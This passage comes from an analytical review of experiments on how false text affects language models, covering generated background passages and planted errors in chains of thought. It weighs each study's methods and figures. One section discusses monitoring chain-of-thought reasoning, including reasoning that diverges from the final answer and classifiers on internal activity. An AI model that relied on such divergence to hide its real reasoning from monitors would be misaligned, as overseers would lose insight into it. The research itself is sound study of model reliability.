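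A value this small is compatible with critical errors always leading to wrong answers. Suppose that true passages lead to right answers half the time, and so do the four in five false passages that contain only peripheral errors. Suppose also that the remaining fifth of false passages contain a critical error and never lead to right answers. False passages overall then lead to right answers 40% of the time. When both scores are yes or no, Somers' D is the difference between the two rates, here 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

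The correlation could also overstate the effect of errors. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA's passages were less factual when the topic's Wikipedia page had fewer views. The reader model probably encodes less information about such topics too, so it would give more wrong answers even if the passage had no influence on it. Testing the reader on the question alone would help separate these explanations, but CONNER compares each passage with irrelevant ones, which may themselves cause wrong answers.

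Relevance could still matter despite the near-zero correlations. If almost every generated passage is on topic, relevance cannot separate good answers from bad ones, even though an irrelevant passage would be useless. The relevance measure is also noisy, which would weaken its correlation with validity even if relevance mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues compared the measures with human ratings on Natural Questions, the agreement for relevance ranged from 0.37 for FLAN-T5's passages to 0.69 for DPR's.

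One comparison within a single model seems to count against the idea that more factual passages lead to better answers. When FLAN-T5 had a few example passages to imitate, its share of factually consistent passages fell from 58% to 21%, while its share of valid answers rose from 32.5% to 34.7%. But the three shares reported for those passages (consistent, unverified and inconsistent) add up to 109%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

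I can conclude only that, among generated passages, factuality has the best-supported link to validity, and that the size of its effect is unknown.

### A quality score that counts coherence

Chen and colleagues also combined four of their measures into one score for choosing between passages:

quality = γ₁ × factuality + γ₂ × relevance + γ₃ × paragraph coherence + γ₄ × informativeness,

where each γ is a weight. ChatGPT wrote five passages for each question, and the reader received the one with the highest score. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but valid answers rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%, or about four more in every 500.

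A sum like this lets good style make up for factual errors. In a hypothetical example with equal weights, one passage scores 0.9 for factuality, 0.7 for relevance, 0.6 for coherence and 0.7 for informativeness, a total of 2.9. Another scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.8, a total of 3.15. The second ranks higher although it is much less factual. Any grader that rewards coherence carries this risk. Scoring informativeness adds to the problem because a surprising falsehood scores well on it.

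### Statements that changed an answer

Human ratings give a closer look at how false text does its damage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had the language model GPT-3 write up to 20 short statements about a multiple-choice question. A second model then answered the question once with each statement and once with none. The method keeps whichever answer the second model gave with the highest confidence:

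â = argmaxₐ maxₘ p(a | qₘ),

where q₀ is the bare question and qₘ is the question with statement m in front of it. One test item claims that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. The second model accepted this until it read the generated statement "The player with the lowest score wins."

The method raised accuracy from 64% to 72% on questions about everyday numbers and from 45% to 55% on school science. But it chooses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if a false statement led the model to that answer. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.55 from the question alone, and one false statement out of 20 raises the probability of "four" to 0.92, the method answers "four".

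Two raters judged whether statements were helpful or harmful, using up to 50 from each of two datasets. Each statement had changed the second model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the raters did not know which. Of the statements that had corrected an answer and that the raters judged helpful, 95% were factual, while 86% of those that had misled the model and that the raters judged harmful were not factual.

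The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because raters were told to call a statement harmful if it supported a wrong answer or contradicted the right one, and most such statements are bound to be false. The figure also describes at most 13 statements, since the sample had at most 100 and the raters judged 13% of them harmful. The sample contains only statements that changed the outcome, so it cannot show how often a false statement does not change the answer.

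Among the statements that turned a right answer into a wrong one, raters judged only 39% harmful and considered 21% helpful. Many of these wrong answers therefore came from statements in which people saw nothing wrong, and fact-checking would not have prevented all of them.

### When two passages disagree

Many systems give a model both a generated passage and a retrieved one, in the hope that each will make up for the other's mistakes. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only one of the two passages supports the right answer.

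They started from 12,367 questions in Natural Questions and 20,150 in TriviaQA, and built their test sets in three steps:

1. For each question, they took the top Wikipedia passage from a search program called Contriever and had a language model write a passage of about the same length.
2. The reader answered the question twice, once from each passage alone. They kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which suggests that the answer came from there.
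3. They then kept only questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right.

Finally, the reader received both passages together, in random order. When GPT-4 was both writer and reader, it correctly answered 91% of the Natural Questions items for which the generated passage was right, but only 18% of those for which the retrieved passage was right. The second group included only items it had answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone, so adding its own false passage caused it to fail on the other 82%.

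These errors are critical by design, since each false passage had already led the reader to a wrong answer. They also affect a small share of questions: only the retrieved passage was right for 763 questions, about 6% of the total, and only the generated passage was right for 1,120, or 9%. Adding the generated passage to the retrieved one lost about 628 right answers in the first group and gained about 1,023 in the second. The combination can therefore improve overall accuracy even with a serious weakness that the overall figure hides.

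GPT-4 also seems to have been barely able to tell which passage was right. It answered about 1,158 of these 1,883 questions correctly, compared with the 1,120 it would have answered correctly by always following the generated passage.

In one example, the question was what the Allies in the First World War called the German defence line that the Germans called the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage gives the correct name, the Hindenburg Line, in its third sentence. The passage GPT-3.5 generated opens by repeating the question's wording and giving "Westwall" as the answer. It then dates the line's construction to between 1936 and 1940, after the First World War, so a careful reader could have rejected the passage without checking another source.

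### Why the generated passage won

Tan and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the models' preference for generated passages over retrieved ones. With GPT-3.5, the preference hardly changed on Natural Questions when the retrieved passage came first. With Llama 2, it persisted when they replaced Contriever's passages with ones that people had marked as containing the answer.

The reader might also have favoured passages that agreed with its own answer. A test of this explanation used only questions where the reader's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both passages. In the group where the retrieved passage was right, 342 questions remained for GPT-4, which still followed the generated passage on 66% of them and the retrieved one on 19%.

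Tan and colleagues found two likely causes of the preference, one of which is similarity to the question. Generated passages, even wrong ones, shared more words with the question than retrieved passages did, and the preference was generally stronger where this difference was larger. This evidence is only correlational. They tried to vary similarity directly, but had trouble getting models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

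The other cause is completeness, which Tan and colleagues did test. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of about 100 words, so a passage can end before its point is complete. Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages, then cut these to the same length. When GPT-3.5's answer matched one of the two passages, it matched the generated one about 88% of the time if that passage was complete and 74% if it was cut at the end of a sentence. For the larger Llama 2 model, the share fell from 80% to 63%. Cutting in the middle of a sentence made little further difference. Completeness explains part of the preference, but the models still favored the generated passages after they were cut.

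Later work is relevant to these explanations but does not repeat the experiment. Tan and colleagues found that models usually favored their own passages most strongly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, which would mean that models prefer model-written text in general. However, that result concerns which texts models select, not which of two conflicting passages they answer from.

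*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) covers search programs instead of readers. Contriever strongly favoured human-written text after training on a human-written collection (+96.4 on the paper's scale) and favoured model-written text after training on a model-written version of it (−49.7). If training affects readers' preferences in the same way, those preferences could change between model generations. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models as readers, all from 2023 or earlier, so the 18% figure is not a good estimate for current models.

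### Passages used only as search queries

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the generated passage away from the reader. In a method called HyDE, a model writes a hypothetical document that answers the question, and a search program uses it to look for real ones. The program turns the document d and the question q into lists of numbers, g(d) and g(q), and searches for real passages close to their average:

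v = (g(d) + g(q)) / 2.

The reader receives only the passages that the search retrieves, so it never receives the errors in the hypothetical document itself. A document with the false claim that Vienna has four million inhabitants will still resemble real passages about Vienna and the Danube. A critical error could still do harm by changing which passages the search retrieves. For example, a document that credits "The Glory of Love" to Irving Berlin might bring back passages about Berlin's songs.

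The rationale for HyDE is that a generated document can be wrong in its details and still lead to the right evidence. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether these documents are hypothetical or reproduce evidence the models saw in training. They tested HyDE and a similar method with seven language models on three fact-checking datasets. They called a claim *matched* if at least one sentence in its generated document followed from the evidence that human annotators had marked as correct.

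With GPT-4o-mini writing the documents, 84% of the claims in FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia, were matched. The next table shows how much of the correct evidence appeared among the top five search results:

| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| HyDE, matched claims | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| HyDE, unmatched claims | 23.4% | 50.8% |

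HyDE beat the plain search on average, but on unmatched claims it scored below the plain search's overall average. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the gains may come largely from knowledge the model already had, and that HyDE may help less with new or obscure topics. They don't claim to have shown that training on the evidence caused the gains.

The comparison is incomplete because the plain search's figure covers all claims, and the unmatched ones may be harder. If the plain search found only 15% of the evidence for the unmatched FEVER claims, HyDE's 23.4% would be an improvement there too. With four of the seven models, HyDE's score on unmatched FEVER claims was higher than even the plain search's overall average.

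Even if the conclusion holds, a document may still be useful despite its errors. It counts as a match if a single sentence follows from the evidence, even if its other sentences are wrong. To find out how much those other errors matter, researchers would have to change them, leave the matching sentence alone, and run the search again.

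## Experiments that plant an error in a chain of thought

With a chain of thought, researchers can make such a change themselves. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model solves a problem in writing, and the researchers keep the chain only if its answer is right.
2. They split the chain into steps, usually at sentence ends or blank lines, and pick one.
3. They make that step false, either by a rule (such as adding 1 to a number) or by having a language model write a mistake.
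4. They delete everything after it and have the model continue, as though it had written the false step itself.
5. They compare the new answer with the right one.

In an example from Jia and Mu, the model wrote that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. They change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12, then delete the later steps because these contain the right total, which the model could copy. If the model then writes that she has 12 apples, it has propagated the error.

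False background passages may be more common on obscure topics. Experiments that plant an error avoid this difficulty because they test the same model on the same problem with a true step and with a false one.

### The first studies

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on eight multiple-choice datasets. They changed "24%" to "20%" in one chain of thought for a question about televisions. The model correctly worked out that 20% of 30% is 6%, found that 6% was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

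They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake. The area over that curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed, was 0.07 on ARC Easy (school science questions) and 0.52 on AQuA (algebra problems). Without a chain of thought, the model answered 96% of the science questions correctly but 28% of the algebra problems, so it seems to have relied more on its written reasoning for the algebra, where it needed that reasoning more. Some answers would have changed even without the mistake, because the model sampled a new continuation each time.

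Yee and colleagues added a distinction between explicit and silent recovery. They planted errors in chains from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B and had people read every continuation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of errors that raised a number by 1, and Claude 3 Opus from 68%. GPT-4 recovered explicitly in 51% of cases and Claude in 3%. Even the 3% is a lenient count by the definition of self-correction used here, because the annotators also counted a recovery as explicit if the model redid the calculation without mentioning the mistake.

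Both models recovered more often when the planted number was off by 101 instead of 1. GPT-4 recovered from 98% of these larger errors and Claude from 90%. GPT-4's open recoveries rose to 81%, while all of Claude's improvement was silent. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of miscopied numbers and 79% of miscalculated ones, but from only 26% of miscalculated ones that already appeared twice. These results fit the idea that a model uses its own text as evidence.

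### One model on easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu ran the largest test of how difficulty affects propagation. Their main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. They took problems from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles that earlier models did badly on). They obtained 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correct chains.

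On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operator. On the other two sets, they used five kinds of text edit: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right answer, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy, and contradicting a fact. They repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

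| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy before any edit | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma, silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Gemma, self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemma, propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama, propagation | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, propagation | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, planted errors reach the final answer more often as accuracy falls. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends on its chain of thought for hard tasks but not for easy ones.

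The DeepSeek model does not fit this pattern. It solved only 20% of BIG-Bench Hard, yet it propagated errors there less than half as often as Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training, which rewards checking. Another possible cause is that they edited the numbered steps the model writes after it has finished thinking, and any thinking still in its context would have contained the right solution.

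The figure of 40.9% is also too high. Two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found propagation in 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. In most of the disputed cases, the scoring program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. The two people found propagation in 15% of the continuations from MMLU. The two groups contained only 25 and 27 continuations, too few to establish that the rates for the two benchmarks differ.

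### Does difficulty explain nearly everything?

Jia and Mu acknowledge that the comparison across datasets mixes the effect of task difficulty with that of the kind of edit, because GSM8K was both the easiest set and the only one with numerical edits. They therefore ran text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on some harder tasks, including the three computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They then fitted a regression on all 28,584 continuations to predict propagation from the task's difficulty and the kind of edit. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

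These are shares of the variation that the regression explains, which is about 11% of the total, going by the rates that Jia and Mu report.

The direct comparisons also show a much larger role for the kind of edit:

| Gemma's propagation rate | Numerical edits | Text edits |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 64.5% | 18.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Object counting | 16.2% | 24.2% |

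On multistep arithmetic, changing the kind of edit shifts the rate by 46 points, whereas with text edits, switching from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic raises it by only 12 points.

The regression did not detect this because Jia and Mu gave multistep arithmetic its own level at the top of the difficulty scale, and that level contained only numerical edits. The regression therefore attributed any effect of numerical edits on this task to difficulty. Pooling the task with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard lowers difficulty's share only to 97.1%, but two-thirds of the data are text edits on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so the kind of edit does not vary among them.

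Jia and Mu also describe the rise from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on multistep arithmetic as sixteenfold. But most of the numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus, and 2.6% of these propagated. The edits that changed a number are more like the edits on multistep arithmetic, and 8.6% of them propagated. Measured from that rate, the rise is about sevenfold, which is still large.

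A false number probably does this much damage only when the calculation uses it and the model has no easy way to get the right one. On GSM8K, the model can often redo a small sum without writing it down. On multistep arithmetic, a confident claim about the answer is not part of the calculation, so the model can ignore it and keep computing. Jia and Mu similarly attribute the low rates for numerical edits on logic and counting tasks to the edits being off-topic.

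Some planted errors may not have been critical. In one published example, the model has to evaluate "not(True) and False", and the planted step is that not(True) is True. The correct answer is False, but a model that used the planted step would also reach it, because "True and False" is False.

The best evidence that a question's difficulty affects how often errors propagate comes from within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu made the same five kinds of edit. Gemma got 93% of high-school psychology questions right, and 7.5% of the errors planted in them reached its final answer. For college mathematics, the figures were 36% and 52%. Subjects differ in other ways too, but it would be hard to explain a sevenfold range by those differences alone. They could still have a substantial effect.

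### Bypass or self-correction: it depends on the judge

Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, sort the right answers into bypass and self-correction. When they reclassified 15,336 of these continuations under four differently worded prompts, the share of bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share of propagation did not change, because any wrong final answer counted as propagation.

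The prompt's wording matters so much because many continuations use the right value without comment, for instance by treating not(True) as False despite the planted claim. These continuations count as bypass only under a strict prompt, where self-correction requires some sign that the model noticed the error.

Two annotators applied the stricter definition to 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97% of them, but with the study's labels on only 76%. Of the 119 continuations labelled as self-correction, they classified 86 as bypass. In many of these, the model never addressed the planted claim. Gemma's self-correction rate of 36% on MMLU is therefore probably far too high, and comparing such rates between studies is of little use unless the judges had the same instructions.

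### Reasoning models that recover from almost anything

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They changed each chain in seven ways at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. The problems covered mathematics, science and logic. In all, they collected about 2.9 million continuations.

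A model counts as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Most models were robust on nearly every problem after nearly every change, and the smallest model did worst.

Recovery made the chains longer. This table lists the seven changes and how much each lengthened the reasoning, leaving out the inserted text itself:

| Change to the chain | Median change in length, nine models |
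|---|---|
| True next step written by another model | +6% |
| Whole chain so far reworded | −37% |
| Last step replaced by a Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Random characters inserted in the last step | +18% |
| Wrong next step | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Last step replaced by the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% |

Recovering from a wrong step took fairly little extra text, while an irrelevant paragraph more than doubled the length. The averages von Recum and colleagues report are much higher, partly because one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote over 300% more after every change. It did so even after a true step, so its extra text was not a response to errors.

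The selection of problems makes recovery look easier than it is in general. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so that any wrong answer would be due to the change they made. But a problem that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve is easy for one with 32 billion, and Jia and Mu's results for Gemma suggest that errors rarely reach the final answer on easy problems.

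Another test on the logic problems planted up to five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 94.2% to 84.9%. If each wrong step had independently eliminated 5.8% of its right answers, its accuracy would have fallen to 74%, so the later errors did less harm than the first. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% to 46%. Some of that drop may be due to chance rather than the planted errors, since some of these puzzles have only two possible answers and the model could have guessed right when the problems were chosen.

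In another test, one model continued a chain that a different model had started, and recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued it. QwQ-32B recovered on at least 97% of problems whichever model wrote the beginning. The smallest model recovered on 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning.

### Expressed doubt, and the harm done by rewording

After most changes, the models wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right." A language model labelled whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt. In unchanged chains, about 15% of sentences did. The share jumped right after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that ended with the right answer. Even a correct step from another model could prompt a "Wait", after which the model checked the step and accepted it.

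Rewording had the opposite effect. A language model rewrote everything up to the chosen point without changing its content, which reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%. The reasoning models then continued in the same style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their sentences. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including planted errors, although accuracy stayed high.

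Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, and that rewording does harm by removing that doubt. This is plausible, but rewording also replaces the whole chain so far, while the other changes affect only one step. The harm could therefore come from the model having to continue a large amount of unfamiliar text.

They also tried adding the word "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. After unrelated reasoning, this increased the share of problems on which the models were robust by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the position. After a wrong step, it added less than 1 point, but most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. The test shows that a prompt to doubt can bring a model back to the topic, but it is weak evidence on whether doubt is what repairs a planted error.

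### Thirteen models on grade-school problems

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared 13 models, including larger commercial ones. They gave each model a GSM8K problem with the first few steps of a solution and had it finish the solution. In the main test, one equation in those steps had a wrong result.

| Model | Right answers, true steps | Right answers, one false equation |
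|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the false step was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the false step was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash used 33 and wrote that the 89 was a typo.

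The models did far better when the true equation stayed in the text. In a second test, the researchers kept it and added a line such as "The problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4". Ministral 3B lost 7 points, compared with 58 when the false result replaced the true one. GPT-4 likewise recovered better from miscopied numbers than from miscalculated ones.

The strongest models could probably solve nearly all of these problems from the question alone. Their scores show that a false equation does not stop them from solving easy problems, but not how they would handle an error in problems that are hard for them.

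### Wrong reasoning, then a right answer

A reasoning model writes its thinking first and then a separate final response. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started the model's thinking with text by GPT-5 that contained an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. They scored the thinking and the final response separately.

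Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking and still gave the right answer. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH500, a harder set. In one case, the thinking ended with $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct. On GSM8K, these models corrected the error within their thinking less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, corrected it within its thinking in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500.

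Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and argue that the models detect the error internally. The effect persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not merely memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question during the final response, so the models were not simply solving the problem again from the question.

Neither test rules out a simpler explanation. The thinking still contains "3 + 4", so a model that writes out its solution again in the final response may just compute the sum correctly the second time, without detecting the error in the first attempt.

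Internal evidence gives some support to the idea that models detect these errors. Phan and colleagues measured the average difference in internal activity between final responses that followed wrong thinking and those that followed correct thinking. Adding this difference while Qwen3-4B worked on the corrupted GSM8K problems raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped the models find mistakes in solutions written by others. On problems with no planted error, the gains were mostly small.

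The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. On GSM8K problems where their unaided thinking reached a wrong result, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time. Selection may explain much of this gap, because errors can be planted in any problem, including the many a model can solve, while a model's own errors are concentrated on problems it finds hard.

### Why the results differ

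Some models appear in more than one of these studies, which makes it easier to see what the experimenters' choices contributed.

Llama 3.1 8B propagated 12% of numerical errors on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's study, but its accuracy fell by 35 points in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's *Fragile Thoughts*. Jia and Mu used only problems the model had solved by itself, which were 55% of the total in their setup. *Fragile Thoughts* used problems whether or not the model could solve them alone, and a correct partial solution brought its accuracy to 96%. The model evidently relied on the steps it was given for many problems, so it is not surprising that a false step did more harm. *Fragile Thoughts* also always changed the result of an equation, whereas Jia and Mu sometimes changed only an operator.

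In Jia and Mu's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B propagated 17% of errors on BIG-Bench Hard. On logic puzzles from the same collection, it gave the right answer 94% of the time after von Recum and colleagues planted a wrong step. They used only puzzles that eight other models had also solved, and they planted the step in the middle of the model's thinking, so the model still had plenty of room to check.

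In Phan and colleagues' study, the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model was among those that seldom corrected an error within their thinking. The same model recovered from a single wrong step in 95% of cases in von Recum and colleagues' logic test, where the models' output often included explicit doubts about the planted text. The wrong step in that test followed a stretch of the model's own hesitant reasoning, whereas Phan and colleagues put GPT-5's text at the very start, so the model had no earlier work to compare it with. If models imitate the tone of what they have just read, as the rewording results suggest, a confident opening might also have made the model less likely to check the text. Nobody has tested this by planting the same error in both a confident and a hesitant style.

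### What follows for monitoring

Jia and Mu are pessimistic about catching a model's mistakes by reading its chain of thought. On easy tasks, the model ignores false steps, so an error in the chain causes a false alarm, and a chain without errors may leave out a shortcut the model used. Monitoring is most needed on hard tasks, where the answer does depend on the chain, but these tasks also leave the least time to intervene before the model follows a false step to its final answer.

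The claim about easy tasks goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a model that bypasses a false step may still use true ones. It might combine the written steps with its own calculation and rely on the calculation when the two disagree. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a chain can accurately reflect the model's reasoning even if the model often bypasses false steps.

The part about hard tasks depends on when the output takes effect. If an agent sends a payment as soon as it works out the amount, a monitor has to find the error before then. But if a person reads the finished solution before using it, there is no such deadline, and high propagation helps because the error that caused the wrong answer appears in the text.

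A monitor might also use the model's internal activity. Jia and Mu trained a small classifier on Gemma's internal activity, and it predicted with 86% accuracy whether a continuation would propagate the error. But pushing that activity along a single direction did not change the outcome, and their strongest intervention, which used eight directions, changed it in only 14 of 57 propagating cases.

The behavior of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggests a simpler check, which is to compare the end of the thinking with the final answer. If the thinking ends with $20 and the answer is $18, a reader can see that something went wrong without knowing the right answer. If an error in the thinking propagates to the answer, the two match, and the reader can't detect the error this way.

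## Whether the position of a planted error matters, and what these experiments measure

A monitor could save effort by concentrating on the steps where errors do the most harm. Two papers from 2025 disagree about where those steps are.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the first step matters most. They tested two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. They treated everything before the model's first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When the distilled model's early answer was wrong, its full chain reached the right answer 40% less often.

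That is only a correlation, and an early answer can be wrong because the first step ended too soon. Liao and colleagues therefore planted errors as well. They took a correct worked solution, changed its result by 1 or 10, placed it at the start of the model's thinking and added the word "Alternatively" for the model to continue from. The distilled model then gave the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the result was left unchanged. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

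Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They had Qwen2.5-7B solve GSM8K problems, then slightly changed a number in its solution or replaced an operator with its inverse, and had the model continue from that point.

| Steps in the chain | Step altered | Kind of error | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 14.6 |
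| 4 | 3 | Number | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 51.7 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 44.0 |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 56.8 |

In chains of the same length, later errors did more damage. Zhang and colleagues call this "late-stage fragility" and suggest that a model becomes less likely to depart from its line of reasoning as it nears the end.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than the table suggests. An appendix to the same paper gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which is almost no trend. The paper doesn't explain why the appendix and the table differ. It also reports no result for step 1, the position that Liao and colleagues consider the most dangerous.

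In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem, changed one or more digits in the results at the ends of its calculations, and pasted the altered reasoning into a new prompt as the model's "previous thought". In one case, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. Given its old reasoning with one digit of the product changed, R1 redid the multiplication and reached the last addition with the right numbers, but wrote the false product as their sum.

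They also tried six word problems with one changed digit. Their reported scores imply that R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the false digit every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time, and o3-mini never. The test is tiny and includes no comparison with early positions, but it shows that commercial reasoning models of early 2025 could accept a wrong result even when the steps before it were right.

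### The line that states the answer

Garcia argues that many experiments of this kind measure copying, which is simpler than reasoning. Worked solutions in GSM8K and similar test sets usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Altering the last part of such a solution also alters the stated answer, which the model may just copy.

To test this, Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, problems with complete solutions and asked for the answer. In each test, Garcia planted errors throughout one third of the solution and left the rest intact. Garcia then repeated the tests with solutions that had no answer line.

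| Part with errors | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points. Without it, they lowered accuracy by 4 points, slightly less than errors in the middle third did. The model did need the solutions, because it got only 6% of the problems right from the question alone. Garcia reports the sample size for the 76-point drop as 100 problems in one place and 300 in another, but chance could not explain a difference this large at either size.

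Another experiment combined true and false reasoning with true and false answer lines. The model's accuracy was 95% when the reasoning was false but the answer line was right, and 40% when the reasoning was true but the answer line was wrong. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 99% and 35% on the same two combinations.

Garcia then gave more models true reasoning with a wrong stated answer:

| Model | Gave the right answer | Repeated the wrong one |
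|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

The difference between the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters is partly due to wording, because Qwen2.5-7B received a stronger version of the wrong line than Qwen2.5-32B did. When Garcia used the same plainer version for both, and for the 14-billion model between them, they repeated the wrong answer 59%, 6% and 1% of the time. The 100% figure also includes answers that had the wrong line's digits with a stray minus sign. Only 30% of answers matched exactly, though the model's accuracy was zero by either count.

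Size is not the whole explanation, since Qwen3-14B repeated the wrong answer far more often than Qwen2.5-14B did, although the wording differed here too. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that was not trained to follow instructions repeated the wrong answer 90% of the time, so that training is not the main cause either. Larger models may repeat the wrong answer less often partly because they can solve more of the problems on their own. Qwen2.5-32B solved 30% of them from the question alone.

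The wrong answer had this effect only at the end of the solution. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 2% of the time instead of 59%.

### Three controls, and one that is missing

Garcia asks researchers to do three things before they draw conclusions about which steps matter:

1. Show, with a question-only control, that the model needs the chain.
2. Record where the chain states its answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
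3. Alter early, middle and late steps separately, and report every result.

Neither side of the dispute did all of this. Liao and colleagues planted errors at only one position. They also compared a solution that revealed the right answer with one that gave a wrong answer, without a question-only control. Some of the 66-point gap for the distilled model must therefore come from the right answer helping rather than the wrong one hurting. Zhang and colleagues tested several positions but had no question-only control and did not separate the last step from the answer it produced.

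Garcia's list leaves out whether the text after the error stays in place, which matters at least as much as the choices it includes. Garcia's main tests keep that text, so a model that reads an error in the first third also reads the correct later steps and answer. It's no surprise, then, that early errors don't lower accuracy. Most other experiments delete the later text.

Garcia presents one test as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' experiment, and finds that without the answer line, the position most sensitive to errors shifts from the end of the chain to the middle. But Lanham and colleagues had the model continue from the mistake, so it could not copy the original answer line. The criticism that the model may be copying a stated answer applies fully to experiments that keep the rest of the chain. When researchers delete the rest, it applies mainly to errors planted in the step that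 produces the answer.

### How much of the dispute is left

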